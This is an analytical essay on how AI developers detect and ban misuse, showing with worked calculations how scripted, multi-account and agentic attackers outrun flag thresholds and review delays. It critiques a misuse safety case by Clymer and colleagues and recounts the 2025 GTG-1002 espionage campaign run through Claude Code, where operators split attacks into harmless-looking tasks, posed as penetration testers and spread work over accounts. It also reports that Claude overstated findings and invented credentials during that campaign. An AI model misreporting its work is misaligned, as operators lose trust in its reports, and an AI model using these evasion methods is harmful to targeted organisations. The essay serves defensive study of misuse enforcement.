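# Automated attackers and the time available to stop AI misuse

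## How misuse enforcement works and why attack speed matters

Misuse enforcement is how a company finds and stops people who use its AI model for forbidden purposes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sell access to large language models and publish rules on what customers may not do with them. The list in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) includes weapons development, harassment and attempts to bypass the company's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but the training sometimes fails, and some users look for a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model answers what it would normally refuse. The companies therefore also monitor how customers use the models and act on what they find.

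Misuse enforcement can happen before or after the user receives an answer. Request-time blocking is an automatic check that can stop a request or an answer before the user receives the result. Account enforcement means warning, restricting, suspending or banning an account for past activity. It often relies on after-the-fact review, in which people or machines go through logged requests once the user already has the answers.

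A developer that relies on account enforcement therefore accepts that some harmful answers will get out. The number depends on the response window and the attack tempo. The response window is the time from the first harmful request to the moment the developer cuts the attacker off. Attack tempo is the number of harmful requests or actions per unit of time, summed over all the attacker's accounts and sessions. The product of the two is the number of requests or actions the attacker gets in. For a long time attackers were mostly people typing requests by hand, so a window of an hour or a day allowed little harm. A program can send as many requests in an hour as a person could type in months.

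### One request, from flag to ban

When a user asks a model for help making a poison, the request goes to a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are themselves versions of Claude, the company's language model, prompted or specially trained to detect particular kinds of violation in real time. Several run at once. Microsoft runs classifiers on both prompts and answers in Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for OpenAI's models, and gives each harmful passage a severity level. If the severity level is high enough, the request is flagged. Classifiers run at machine speed, so a user who sends harmful requests faster is also flagged faster.

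AI companies usually wait for several flags before closing an account, because a single alarming sentence may come from a novelist or a toxicologist. Microsoft scores patterns of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional, as repeated jailbreak attempts do. It also offers business customers a separate tool that scores each of their end users for abuse, using a weighted combination of flags from several models. According to OpenAI's developer documentation on safety checks, the company returns an error and sends a warning email when an organisation hits high risk thresholds "repeatedly". Anthropic warns customers of its API, the interface through which programs send requests, when violations across the whole API account pass certain thresholds. Google reserves manual review for projects that look suspicious "consistently", according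 to its *Abuse monitoring*.

All of this depends mainly on the number of requests. An attacker who works a hundred times faster reaches the threshold in a hundredth of the time, but by then has received about as many answers as a slow one. If enforcement involved nothing else, speed would hardly matter.

Reviewing a flagged account or conversation takes time. At OpenAI, trained staff read the surrounding exchange and look at behaviour over time, since an automatic system can detect a worrying signal without identifying what the user meant. At Microsoft, an AI model does the first review by default, and an employee steps in when the model's confidence is too low. That employee works from a secured workstation and needs a manager's approval to see the text. These are sensible protections for customers' privacy, but they take the same time whether the account is sending one request a minute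 or ten a second. Google keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days to detect violations, so a review can begin weeks after the event.

After the review, the provider decides what to do, often giving the customer a warning and a grace period. Microsoft emails the customer and, unless the abuse is severe or recurring, typically offers a chance to explain or fix the problem before any suspension. Google may write to the customer, limit use or suspend access temporarily, and keeps permanent closure as a last resort. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, the company stops an organisation's access if high-risk requests continue past a time threshold, "usually seven days". For computer security, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a quicker response, a temporary loss of access once suspicious activity passes set thresholds. Even under this policy, if a business has given OpenAI a separate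 identifier for each of its end users, OpenAI cuts off an individual user after human review and warnings.

The enforcement delay is the part of the response window between the signal that triggers action and the cut-off, and it can vary enormously from case to case. Most of it comes before the ban itself, which takes almost no time. OpenAI, for example, aims to revoke access immediately once it has established a bannable offence. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 44 a minute. The total includes people in unsupported countries and breaches of the terms of service as well as misuse, but at that volume automated systems almost certainly make most of the decisions, so many bans probably happen quickly. Some are wrong, and Anthropic reversed about 42,000 on appeal in the same period. The long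 delays occur in cases that need judgement, and a skilled attacker will try to make their activity look like one of those cases.

A banned attacker can return under another name. OpenAI may ban the same user's other accounts and take steps to detect new ones, and Anthropic has defences against fraudulent sign-ups. If the attacker is a customer of a business that built its product on OpenAI's models, much depends on that business. OpenAI asks it to keep blocked users from opening new accounts. The business must also send the same identifier for each user in every interface and session, because the identifier does not carry over automatically. Identity checks at least give the developer more time. *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (Gülen, 2025) reported a plan to require government-issued ID from organisations that want access to certain models, with each ID able to verify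 only one organisation every 90 days. This would delay an attacker with one passport but would do less against someone with a supply of stolen ones.

### Where tempo comes from

A person using a chatbot has to read each answer, think, and type the next question. One request a minute is fast for a person, and nobody keeps up that pace all night.

A scripted client is an ordinary program that works through a prepared list of requests and saves the answers, so nobody has to type each request or read each answer as it arrives. Its speed depends on how fast the model responds and on the developer's rate limit, which caps how many requests a customer may send in a given time. A simple script lacks judgement, so if the model refuses, it can only do what its author foresaw, such as trying the next wording on the list.

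Running many sessions or accounts at once raises an attack's tempo without making any one of them faster. Extra sessions inside one account still add to a counter that covers the whole account, such as the one behind Anthropic's API warnings. Extra accounts avoid that counter because each starts with a clean record, and each can keep to a human pace to avoid standing out. An attacker may open such accounts, buy them or steal them. Using a victim's stolen credentials or cloud account to run AI models at the victim's expense is called LLMjacking. A ban then affects the victim's account, and the thief moves to the next one.

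An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and acting on the results without a person directing each step. One instruction can set off hundreds of requests, each shaped by the result of the one before. An agent can look for another way in when it meets an unexpected login page that would stop a simple script. The individual steps may also look harmless, which is one reason Anthropic summarises interactions and examines the summaries together for behaviour that appears to break the rules only in aggregate.

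OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a "Watch Mode" for when the agent's visual browser is in a sensitive context, such as an open email or bank account. The agent pauses if the user goes inactive or leaves the conversation, so its pace depends on the user's attention. An attacker who builds their own agent loop on an API has no reason to include such a pause.

These sources of speed multiply one another. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mentions an operation that Anthropic traced to two people it described as undergraduate students in Hunan, China. They ran what the company called agent swarms against roughly fifty organisations. Two people typing by hand could not have worked on that many targets at nearly the same time.

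Speed also makes an attacker easier to detect. Anthropic compares each account's activity with typical usage and treats an unusual spike as a possible sign of abuse. Ten requests a second from a week-old account is suspicious whatever the requests contain. How much this helps depends on what happens after a person or an automated system detects the spike.

### How many answers get out

A small calculation shows where the problem lies. All its numbers are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic rather than measured from any developer's system. It uses only expected values, which are averages over many attackers, so any single attacker may do better or worse.

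Let *p* be the probability that the classifier flags a given harmful request, *m* the number of flags that triggers enforcement, *r* the rate at which requests arrive and *D* the enforcement delay. Assume also that the model still answers flagged requests, so that a flag counts towards a ban and does nothing else. Drawing one flag takes 1/*p* requests on average, and drawing *m* of them takes *m*/*p*. While the delay runs, another *rD* requests arrive. An account therefore gets

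*m*/*p* + *rD*

answers before the cut-off, and *k* accounts that the developer fails to connect with one another get *k* times as many.

Suppose the classifier flags one harmful request in ten (*p* = 0.1), three flags trigger enforcement (*m* = 3), and the delay is an hour.

| | Person, one request a minute | Script, ten requests a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers before the trigger (*m*/*p*) | 30 | 30 |
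| Answers during the delay (*rD*) | 60 | 36,000 |
| Total | 90 | 36,030 |
| Response window | 90 minutes | 60 minutes 3 seconds |

The script's response window is shorter than the person's because it draws three flags in about three seconds rather than half an hour. The developer therefore closes the script's account sooner, but by then has given it 400 times as many answers. To hold the script to the person's 90 answers, the developer would have to cut the delay from an hour to six seconds. No human reviewer can read a conversation in context in six seconds, let alone write to the customer and wait for a reply.

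A better classifier therefore does little against a fast attacker if it is used only to count flags. Raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the person's total from 90 answers to 66, but the script's only from 36,030 to 36,006. Treating a burst of activity as a flag in its own right brings the trigger forward by a second or two, which helps a great deal if a machine then suspends the account at once, but hardly at all if the case joins a queue. A rate limit does more, since a cap of one request a second would hold the script to 3,630 answers in the hour.

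An attacker can get around a rate limit by using more accounts. Four hundred unconnected accounts, each at the person's pace of one request a minute, collect 36,000 answers in total, about as many as the single script, and none of them shows a spike. Connecting the accounts helps only partly while the review delay stays long. A hundred accounts at that pace get 9,000 answers if the developer treats them separately. If the developer pools their flags and closes all of them with one decision, they still get 6,030, because all hundred keep working through the hour of review.

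The delay could also be longer than an hour. If it were seven days, the script's total would pass six million. That total doesn't apply to OpenAI's seven-day threshold, because OpenAI also returns errors during that time, and an attacker gets nothing from a request that ends in an error.

The assumption that flagged requests still get answers holds in some places and fails in others. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, describes a case where it held. OpenAI suspended some users' accounts, but only after they had received step-by-step guides. OpenAI's cybersecurity page also points that way. It describes blocking individual requests as an additional measure for customers with "zero data retention", an arrangement that limits OpenAI's storage of their traffic. This suggests that for everyone else, OpenAI relies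 mainly on restricting access to the model.

However, AI companies can also block some content in real time. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that an automated check may run before a response reaches the user, and the product may then withhold the content. The company's developer documentation describes a similar measure for suspect users, who see nothing if the check fails. Anthropic can stop Claude from responding entirely in what it calls a narrow set of cases. Microsoft evaluates and filters prompts and answers in Azure in real time, separately from its search for patterns of abuse.

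Blocking flagged requests reduces the number of answers an attacker gets only slightly unless the classifier is good. If the developer blocks every flagged request, a share 1 − *p* still gets through. With *p* at 0.1, the person gets 81 answers instead of 90, and the script gets 32,427 instead of 36,030. With *p* at 0.99, the script would get about 360. A classifier too weak to stop individual requests can still be good enough to identify a slow attacker, who has to keep returning with more requests, but a fast attacker leaves little time for this.

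### Harm that stops growing and harm that doesn't

Whether 36,030 answers are worse than 90 depends on the attacker's goal. Some goals have a saturation point, a number of answered requests beyond which further answers don't help the attacker. For example, someone who needs a working method for one particular thing needs no more answers after getting it. In such cases, a limited number of answers provides all the uplift, meaning the increase in the attacker's chance of causing harm that comes from using the AI model.

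If an attacker needs 100 answers, the ban narrowly stops the person, who has 90 when it arrives. The script has its 100 after ten seconds, an hour before the developer closes the account. Cutting that delay to half an hour, or even one minute, would not help; it has to be under seven seconds to stop the script in time. (By the same logic, the script's other 35,930 answers do no extra damage.) If 20 answers were enough, even an instant ban would on average come too late for either attacker, because the three flags that trigger it take 30 requests to collect. The developer would then have to catch a larger share of requests, act on fewer flags or block the answers themselves. Any estimate of how well bans work therefore depends heavily on where the saturation point is assumed to be and how fast the attacker is expected to reach it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer,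 Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes an explicit assumption about this. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a stated setting.

Other kinds of harm grow with every request. Each new message is worth as much to a spammer as the last, and a thief running models on somebody else's cloud account adds to the bill for as long as the access lasts. Distillation, which here means training one model on the outputs of another without the provider's permission, also does more harm over a long stretch, since more outputs make more training data. A slow ban is still useful against these attackers. The script that loses its account after an hour has taken 36,030 answers, but in a week it would have taken more than six million, so the ban has prevented over 99 per cent of the harm, and halving the delay would roughly halve the rest.

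That saving lasts only as long as the attacker stays out. If each account is banned after about an hour, an attacker who can open a new one within a minute loses only about a minute per hour, and the total grows almost as fast as it would without bans. An attacker who must wait 90 days for a new identity document before opening another account can work for only about an hour in three months.

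## A safety case that assumes a slow attacker

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues gives numbers for how many answers an attacker can use and how long the developer takes to react. The developer is hypothetical, so the numbers are examples. Its authors came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation; MIT; the MATS research programme; and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that the safety case's purpose is to let a developer use test results to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

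The safety case's central claim is that an AI assistant with safeguards does not raise expected large-scale harm above a chosen threshold. The developer could measure harm in deaths per year or in money. Clymer and colleagues assume the assistant would be dangerous without safeguards, so the argument depends on how well the safeguards work. They consider a novice attacker with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend.

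### Safeguards measured in hours

The hypothetical developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. It runs one classifier on every request and another on the request and answer together. Both immediately block harmful content and log the incident. A user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and identity checks make it hard to open a new account. The developer pays for reports of jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. Every 24 hours, it retrains the model and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it has found. Clymer and colleagues call this vulnerability patching.

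Since bans and patches take time, the argument has to show that the attacker can't do much in the meantime.

To test the safeguards, the developer hires a red team, people who try to get past them. Experts write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered. Each red-teamer tries to get the answers, in any order and with any wording, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the answer of a model without safeguards). The developer then plots a curve for each person of how many requests they got answered against how much time they spent, which measures the strength of the safeguards by how long it takes to get past them.

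The developer tests the effect of bans separately. In the main test, red-teamers learn when they would have lost their account, and the developer adds a penalty to their time. Actually banning them would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. A second red team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get round the identity checks, and experts adjust the penalty for illegal methods that the testers cannot use.

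In the safety case, a ban therefore only delays the attacker. If replacing an account takes two days and a red-teamer would have lost five accounts, the developer adds ten days to that person's curve. This is reasonable for a novice who replaces accounts one at a time, but an attacker who bought a batch of accounts beforehand would lose only the moment it takes to switch.

### From hours to expected harm

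The uplift model turns these hours into an estimate of harm. For each situation, it multiplies the expected number of attempts in a year (*a*), the expected damage from one success (*D*) and the average chance of success:

R = *a* × *D* × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep going. The model has three versions of p: p_none for no assistant, p_pre for the assistant without safeguards, and p_post for the assistant with safeguards. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

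The paper's formula for the risk with no assistant uses p_pre, which looks like a misprint because the paper's definitions call for p_none. As printed, the formula would give an assistant without safeguards an uplift of zero and any safer assistant a negative uplift, so every model would pass. With p_none, the formula matches the description in the text.

The safeguards enter through one equation:

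p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In this equation, r is the number of harmful requests the novice has had answered so far (in the earlier calculation it was a rate). Q is the number of requests a novice makes per unit of time without safeguards, so r requests take r/Q without them. E(r) is the extra time spent getting past the safeguards for those r requests. It comes from the red team's curves and includes the penalty for bans. The right-hand side is the chance of success by time r/Q for a novice without safeguards. The left-hand side is the same chance for a novice facing safeguards, who reaches it E(r) later.

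Suppose a novice needs 90 answers and uses three a day. Without safeguards, that takes 30 days, after which the novice has, say, a 20 per cent chance of success. If getting past the safeguards for 90 requests takes another 60 days, the novice reaches the same chance on day 90. (The paper treats E(r) as a random variable because some people are better at getting past safeguards than others, but this example uses a single number for simplicity.) Safeguards in this model only delay the project, but the delay reduces harm because many people who would have kept going for 30 days give up before day 90.

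### The assumptions about time

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and acknowledge that some are false, though a developer can choose cautious values for all of them. For example, they assume that the number of attempts per year is fixed and that novices ask the same questions in the same order with or without safeguards. The argument also depends on four figures for time.

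| Quantity | Value | What it does in the argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of a serious attempt | At least two weeks | Nobody causes large-scale harm sooner |
| Useful answers | Three a day | More answers on the same day add nothing |
| Vulnerability patching | Every 24 hours | Removes a jailbreak after a novice has had only a few useful answers |
| Correcting the deployment | Within one month | The developer repairs the safeguards or restricts access before the risk gets too high |

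The month starts when a test predicts that the risk will cross the threshold. The red team therefore keeps working after release, searching the internet and black markets for new jailbreaks as an attacker would.

Clymer and colleagues ran a simulation to check whether a month is soon enough. Novices begin their attempts at random times. At some point someone finds a universal jailbreak (a method that works on practically any question), and from then on every novice makes progress as if the assistant had no safeguards. Averaged over many runs, the risk crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared, so a developer that reacted within one month would have had at least two months left.

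The three months come from example parameters, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary. The printed pseudo-code for the simulation also appears to double-count progress made before the jailbreak, which would exaggerate the risk if the real program did the same. The figure is therefore weak evidence about any actual model. The reason for the lag is more informative. Even with a perfect jailbreak, each novice still needs weeks or months to finish, which gives the developer time to react. Clymer and colleagues point out that a month would be too slow if attackers could finish in a few days.

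### What a script does to these assumptions

A program that sends one request a second sends 86,400 in a 24-hour patch cycle, but the safety case assumes that three are useful. Sixty accounts, each sending one request a minute as a person might, would reach the same total. Even if the classifiers stopped 99 per cent of the requests, 864 would still be answered.

An attacker can save answers for later, so the extra answers are useful even if a novice can use only three a day. The novice in the example needs 90 answers over a month, and a script with a working jailbreak could collect them in a minute and a half. By the time the patch arrived, within a day, the novice would no longer need the model. Saving answers fails only if later questions depend on things the novice doesn't know yet, such as why a particular step went wrong. A script could partly get round this by asking about many possibilities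 in advance, since the 86,400 requests it can make in a day would cover 960 versions of each question. The saved answers would still be a poor substitute for an adviser who can respond to what happened, but they might be good enough for some projects.

The three-a-day limit also affects the red-team test. In deployment, the developer patches every 24 hours, but in the test it patches every 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. Clymer and colleagues add this rule because a red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could otherwise work through the whole set of questions before the first patch, while a real novice would have used the jailbreak only a few times. The rule makes the test more realistic for a slow novice but misleading for a scripted attacker, who can keep using the jailbreak for the rest of the day while the red-teamer faces a new patch after three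 answers. The measured E(r) would then be too high, and the safeguards would look stronger than they are. This is probably the most serious problem, because every later step uses that measurement.

Saved answers also weaken the case for correcting a deployment within a month. In the simulation, a novice's speed depends only on their progress so far and on which assistant is available, so everyone slows down as soon as the developer withdraws the assistant. But a novice with thousands of saved answers would not slow down, so withdrawal would mainly stop people who hadn't yet collected what they needed. The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, which seems doubtful if the jailbreak is a program that anyone can download and run.

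The red team's scores also measure time, but a script can search for jailbreaks unattended. The equation adds E(r) to r/Q as though one person had to do both jobs in turn. With an automated search, the 60 days of evasion in the example might take a day or two of the attacker's own time, plus some money for accounts and computing. Running the search on many accounts at once would also shorten the wait. The novice would then reach a 20 per cent chance of success soon after day 30, and the safeguards would deter few people who were willing to work for a month.

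Human hours were a reasonable measure when people did the searching. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the stricter protections introduced with Claude Opus 4, describes a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past an early version of the classifiers on the first question, only four got past it on all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50.

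Automation has since taken over part of that work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers built a system that improves attacks step by step, and used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, and one for single exchanges with Anthropic's Fable 5 within hours. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 33 hours, because the models, safeguards and testers were all different, and AISI's testers are experts. Anthropic believes it can develop a largely automated method of red-teaming that outperforms the hundreds of people in its bounty programme combined. If a developer can do that, a well-equipped attacker can probably do some of it too, though with less knowledge of the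 safeguards.

The uplift model could account for automated attackers if the developer recorded red-teamers' spending, lost accounts and machine time as well as their hours of attention, and estimated how much of each a novice with $30,000 could afford. Clymer and colleagues let red-teamers use anything a novice could get, including other AI models, so they can already write scripts. The developer would also have to let red-teamers who use scripts keep a jailbreak for as long as a real attacker would.

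### Why the slow attacker may still be realistic

The best reason to assume a slow attacker is that some kinds of harm require physical work. A faster script doesn't make a delivery arrive sooner or shorten a laboratory procedure. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) draws on biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte, the research organisation SecureBio and elsewhere. They described making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as work that demands knowledge and skill, often fails and tends to have bottleneck steps. They thought most of the ways AI could help involve long processes and repeated interactions. If that is right, even an attacker who can ask a question every second will spend most of the time waiting for laboratory work to finish.

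Clymer and colleagues also intend the request limit as an upper bound for the whole project. If experts thought that a novice could use 30 answers on a busy day, the developer would have to put 30 into the model instead of three. The test also gives red-teamers two advantages over real attackers. They can start with the easiest questions, while a novice needs answers in the order the work requires, and they get a score for each answer they submit. In Anthropic's public challenge, one of the questions took at least 40 rounds of this feedback. A real attacker's script can produce 40 attempts in under a minute, but without scores the person running it may not be able to tell which of them is correct.

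Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) summarises a trial that gives some evidence of how much an attacker could gain from a short period of access to a model. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet, and the other also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The plans of the group with Claude scored 63 per cent on average, against 25 per cent for the others, but every participant made critical errors, so even the plans made with Claude weren't workable. The trial used a model from May 2025, and Anthropic didn't repeat it for Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time of the report.

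Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks make answers worse. In the public challenge, jailbroken answers contained less of the relevant detail than answers from an unguarded model on seven of the eight questions. However, the company attributes much of this gap to red-teamers moving on as soon as an answer passed. A script need not stop at that point, since it can ask the same question hundreds of times and save every answer.

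The assumption of a slow attacker is defensible for biological weapons. A novice who needs new advice throughout the project has to keep returning to the model, and each return gives the developer another chance to block the request, patch the jailbreak or ban the account. The assumption is much weaker for a novice who can carry out most of the project from saved answers, and the evidence doesn't yet show how many projects allow this.

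### The response times Anthropic has published

Anthropic has stated response times for real models and justifies them much as Clymer and colleagues do. These are times for repairing a weakness that any customer might exploit, whereas OpenAI's seven-day threshold, described earlier, applies to a single organisation's access.

In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days of finding a jailbreak, but that responding to attacks that exposed a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months. It also said that if it learned of a change that could materially affect its safety argument, such as jailbreaks becoming more widely available, it would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. That happens to be about as long as the arbitrary month in Clymer and colleagues' paper. Another Anthropic document, also from May 2025, gives the aim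 as "within days to weeks", depending on the threat.

Anthropic uses a language model to write many variations of a known jailbreak as training examples. It can train a new classifier on them in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two. It tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. Training on variations of the older half reduced the share of successful attacks in the newer half from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. The classifier also blocked more harmless material, with false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions rising from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Deploying a new classifier can take days more. Faster training would save little time, since most of the delay comes from finding the jailbreak, choosing a response and deploying it.

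Anthropic defends these times by assuming that an attacker needs dozens of answers spread over weeks or months. On that basis, it accepted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak might be available on 10–20% of days, or fewer. Over a 90-day project, a novice would get at most 9 to 18 days of help and couldn't choose which days. That would seriously hinder someone who needs regular advice, but an attacker using a script could collect and save all the answers on one of those days.

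Anthropic recognised that an attacker might get a plan from the model quickly and then carry it out over a longer period without further help. It was not confident about how likely this was and provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis, though it expected its classifiers to reduce the risk from them too. In its 2026 report, Anthropic makes the same assumption about months of work and acknowledges the same uncertainty about a plan made in a single session.

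The later report also shows how response times worked out in practice. Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak for these classifiers since May 2025, a better result than it had predicted. But the jailbreaks that its bounty programme and outside testers found privately "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". The section on rapid response no longer gives a number of days and only lists factors that affect the timing, such as how widely known and how powerful a jailbreak is. Anthropic noted, when it proposed a scale for this, that the industry has no agreed one. The company had also reduced its emphasis on offline monitoring, a form of after-the-fact review, because the results weren't actionable enough. That could make it harder to notice a jailbreak that an attacker keeps secret.

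Any such deadline begins only when the developer knows there is a problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms where Anthropic collects human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, which made them a very different group from anonymous customers. Still, the gap lasted most of a year despite a promise to correct problems within 30 days.

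All these response times depend on the threat developing slowly. Clymer and colleagues say that a developer probably couldn't update its safeguards in time against a much faster one, and they leave that case for future work. They also think their kind of argument is hard to make when a few requests can do significant harm. Cyberattacks are the obvious example, since breaking into a computer network requires no laboratory and AI agents have finished some intrusions in minutes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) thought it odd that Anthropic's August 2026 report still left cyber risks out of its core threat models, although he understood the argument that they might not be catastrophic enough on their own.

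## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In September 2025, hackers used Claude Code, a tool from Anthropic that lets Claude write and run software, to attack about 30 organisations. The main source is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. It confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of the targets.

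### How one operator ran many attacks

An operator began each attack by entering a target into the group's own control program. The program split the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network for weaknesses or checking whether a stolen password worked, and gave each job to a separate instance of Claude. It tracked progress, chose new jobs based on earlier results and ran attacks on several targets at once. Claude mostly used freely available security tools for the hacking. It also recorded each stage in files, so the operators could resume after an interruption or hand the work to colleagues.

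Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work in the attacks. People chose the targets and decided whether an attack should move to its next stage. The company cites the pace, the number of requests and the patterns of activity as evidence, but it doesn't explain how it got a percentage from these.

The figure also appears to leave out the work of building the control program. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the operation and said people had to do it, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein thought that once the program was finished, a human operator could use Claude to do the work of a team of about ten. A ban doesn't take the program away from its owners, so a group with a spare account could in principle resume from its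 saved files. Anthropic doesn't say whether GTG-1002 tried to do this.

### Several requests a second

According to Anthropic, the group sent thousands of requests at the peak of the campaign, at "sustained request rates of multiple operations per second". A summary post that Anthropic published alongside the full report mistakenly gave the rate as thousands of requests per second, and the company corrected it the next day. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, was still using the wrong figure after a congressional hearing on the campaign in December, when it wrote that a system working at that speed had continuous access for two weeks. Even one thousand requests per second would add up to 1.2 billion requests in that time.

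The corrected wording describes a much lower rate. At three requests a second, for example, a system sends 3,000 requests in about 17 minutes. That is still 180 times as fast as a person who sends one request a minute, and nearly a third of the ten requests a second assumed for the script in the earlier calculation.

Anthropic doesn't say whether the rate applies to a single account or to the whole campaign. If it applies to the whole campaign, each part may have looked ordinary. Three requests a second across 30 targets is one request every ten seconds per target, which is probably not unusual for a programmer using Claude Code.

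### Where people still set the pace

Claude had to stop at certain points and wait for an operator's approval. The operators decided whether to go from scanning a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to get further into a network, and which data to take. According to Anthropic's summary post, they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

| Stage | Claude's work | Operator's work | Operator's decision |
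| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | Whether to launch the attack |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | Which data to take |

The reviews took the group little time. Even if the longest review followed the shortest stretch of model work, removing it would save only a seventh of their combined time. If all 30 targets had needed four to six decisions of 2 to 20 minutes each, the reviews would have taken between 4 and 60 hours in total, so one person could have done them in under two working weeks. The real total was probably lower, since most of the attacks failed and many must have ended before the later decisions.

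Waiting for a reviewer could take much longer than the review. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. If Claude finished a stage just after six on a Friday, the result could go unreviewed for 63 hours. That schedule covers only about a quarter of the week. The software could have run all night, but it seems to have been idle most of the time because its operators were off work.

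The operators had good reason to check Claude's work, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. A program can test a password by trying it, but deciding whether a document is secret may require someone who knows the subject. Anthropic says the group had to check every claimed result carefully, and regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

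Anthropic's safeguards caused none of these delays. The group could have hired a night shift, and a more reliable model would need less checking.

### Why the parts looked harmless

Companies pay security specialists, known as penetration testers, to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. The testers scan systems, write code to exploit flaws and try passwords, often with the same free tools that GTG-1002 used. Someone who sees only one of these tasks can't tell whether the owner of the network has agreed to it. The group's control program held the overall plan and gave each instance of Claude only a small part of it. The operators also claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

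Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, gave more detail under oath at the December hearing (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He said the group had hidden where its traffic came from and had spread the work over many accounts, which handled different parts of the attacks on different targets. A reviewer who opened one account would therefore have seen only a few of those parts.

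Anthropic says that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Graham said that one of the company's automated systems flagged the activity and that people immediately began investigating. These systems include classifiers for cyberattacks and YARA rules, which are descriptions of suspicious patterns that software can search for. Anthropic doesn't say which pattern led to the detection, but several may have been noticeable. The group was probing organisations in several countries, whereas a penetration tester normally has one consenting client at a time. It also fed Claude large amounts of data and got back relatively little text, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Claude was sorting through stolen material.

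The earlier formula helps explain why splitting up an attack can hide a slow attacker for much longer than a fast one. Suppose, again only for illustration, that splitting up the work leaves one request in 10,000 suspicious enough to be flagged, and that the developer investigates after three flags. On average, this takes 30,000 requests. A person sending one a minute would need three weeks without sleep to reach that number, while a system sending three a second would reach it in under three hours.

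By then both have sent the same number of requests, so the outcome depends on whether an intrusion takes fewer requests than detection does. The intrusion evidently took fewer for at least a few of GTG-1002's targets.

The real detection also took much longer than three hours. Graham said it came within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity. When Seth Magaziner, a member of Congress, asked why it had taken so long, Graham said the group had hidden its traffic, split the work into harmless-looking pieces and deceived the model. Honest penetration testers probably made detection harder too. They trigger some of the same alarms, so a company that investigated every third flag would spend most of its time on innocent customers.

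Another problem with treating the case as evidence that volume gives attackers away is that Anthropic can describe only the campaigns it detects. A group that attacked a single organisation and stopped after a day would have left much less to notice.

### What the bans came too late to prevent

The bans stopped the group from using the accounts that Anthropic had found. As many as four intrusions had succeeded before Anthropic blocked the hackers, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures and misuse. In one intrusion, the group directed Claude to query internal databases.

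The two stages in the table take three to ten hours of model work in total. This leaves out some steps in between, such as moving between systems inside the victim's network. But two weeks on the group's schedule contain 90 working hours, enough to complete both stages nine times even at the slowest speed, and the group could attack several targets at once.

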